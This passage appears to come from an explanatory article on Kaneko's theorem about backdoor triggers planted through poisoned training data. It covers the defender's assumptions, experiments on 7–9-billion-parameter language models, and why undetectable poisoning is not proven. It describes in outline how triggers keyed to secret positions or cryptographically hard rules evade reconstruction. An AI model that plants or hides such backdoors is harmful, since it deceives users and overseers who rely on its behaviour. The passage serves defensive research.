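- The defender can inspect the whole model and everything it needs to run, and the model does not consult an outside service to recognise triggers.
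- The defender has enough representative inputs, each correctly labelled as a trigger or not.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. A defender who holds only the suspect training set does not know which examples the attacker supplied. Kaneko suggests that trigger examples could come from deliberate testing or from an investigation after an attack, but acknowledges that an attacker can make them hard to find.

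Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agree with the dichotomy. Kaneko tested two trigger rules of the same form, each with a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. Published backdoors based on syntax, writing style and word statistics showed the same pattern.

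Kaneko's theorem covers only reconstructing a trigger rule, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists, finding one trigger or removing the backdoor. It therefore does not prove that defenders can detect every poisoned set. It also does not cover attacks that optimise the training inputs themselves, because these give the model information about V by means other than labels.

The existence of undetectable backdoors in models does not prove that undetectable poisoning is possible either. In the 2022 work, the attacker controls the training process and can write the signature check into the model or manipulate the random numbers used in training. A poisoning attacker supplies only data, so the defender's own training procedure would have to learn the signature check from examples. Even if it did, the attack might still be detectable from the data, for instance through odd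 strings that always appear with the wrong label.

Poisoned data can also be undetectable when the model has no backdoor. In the example with encrypted labels, the resulting filter is just a single cut-off in the wrong place.
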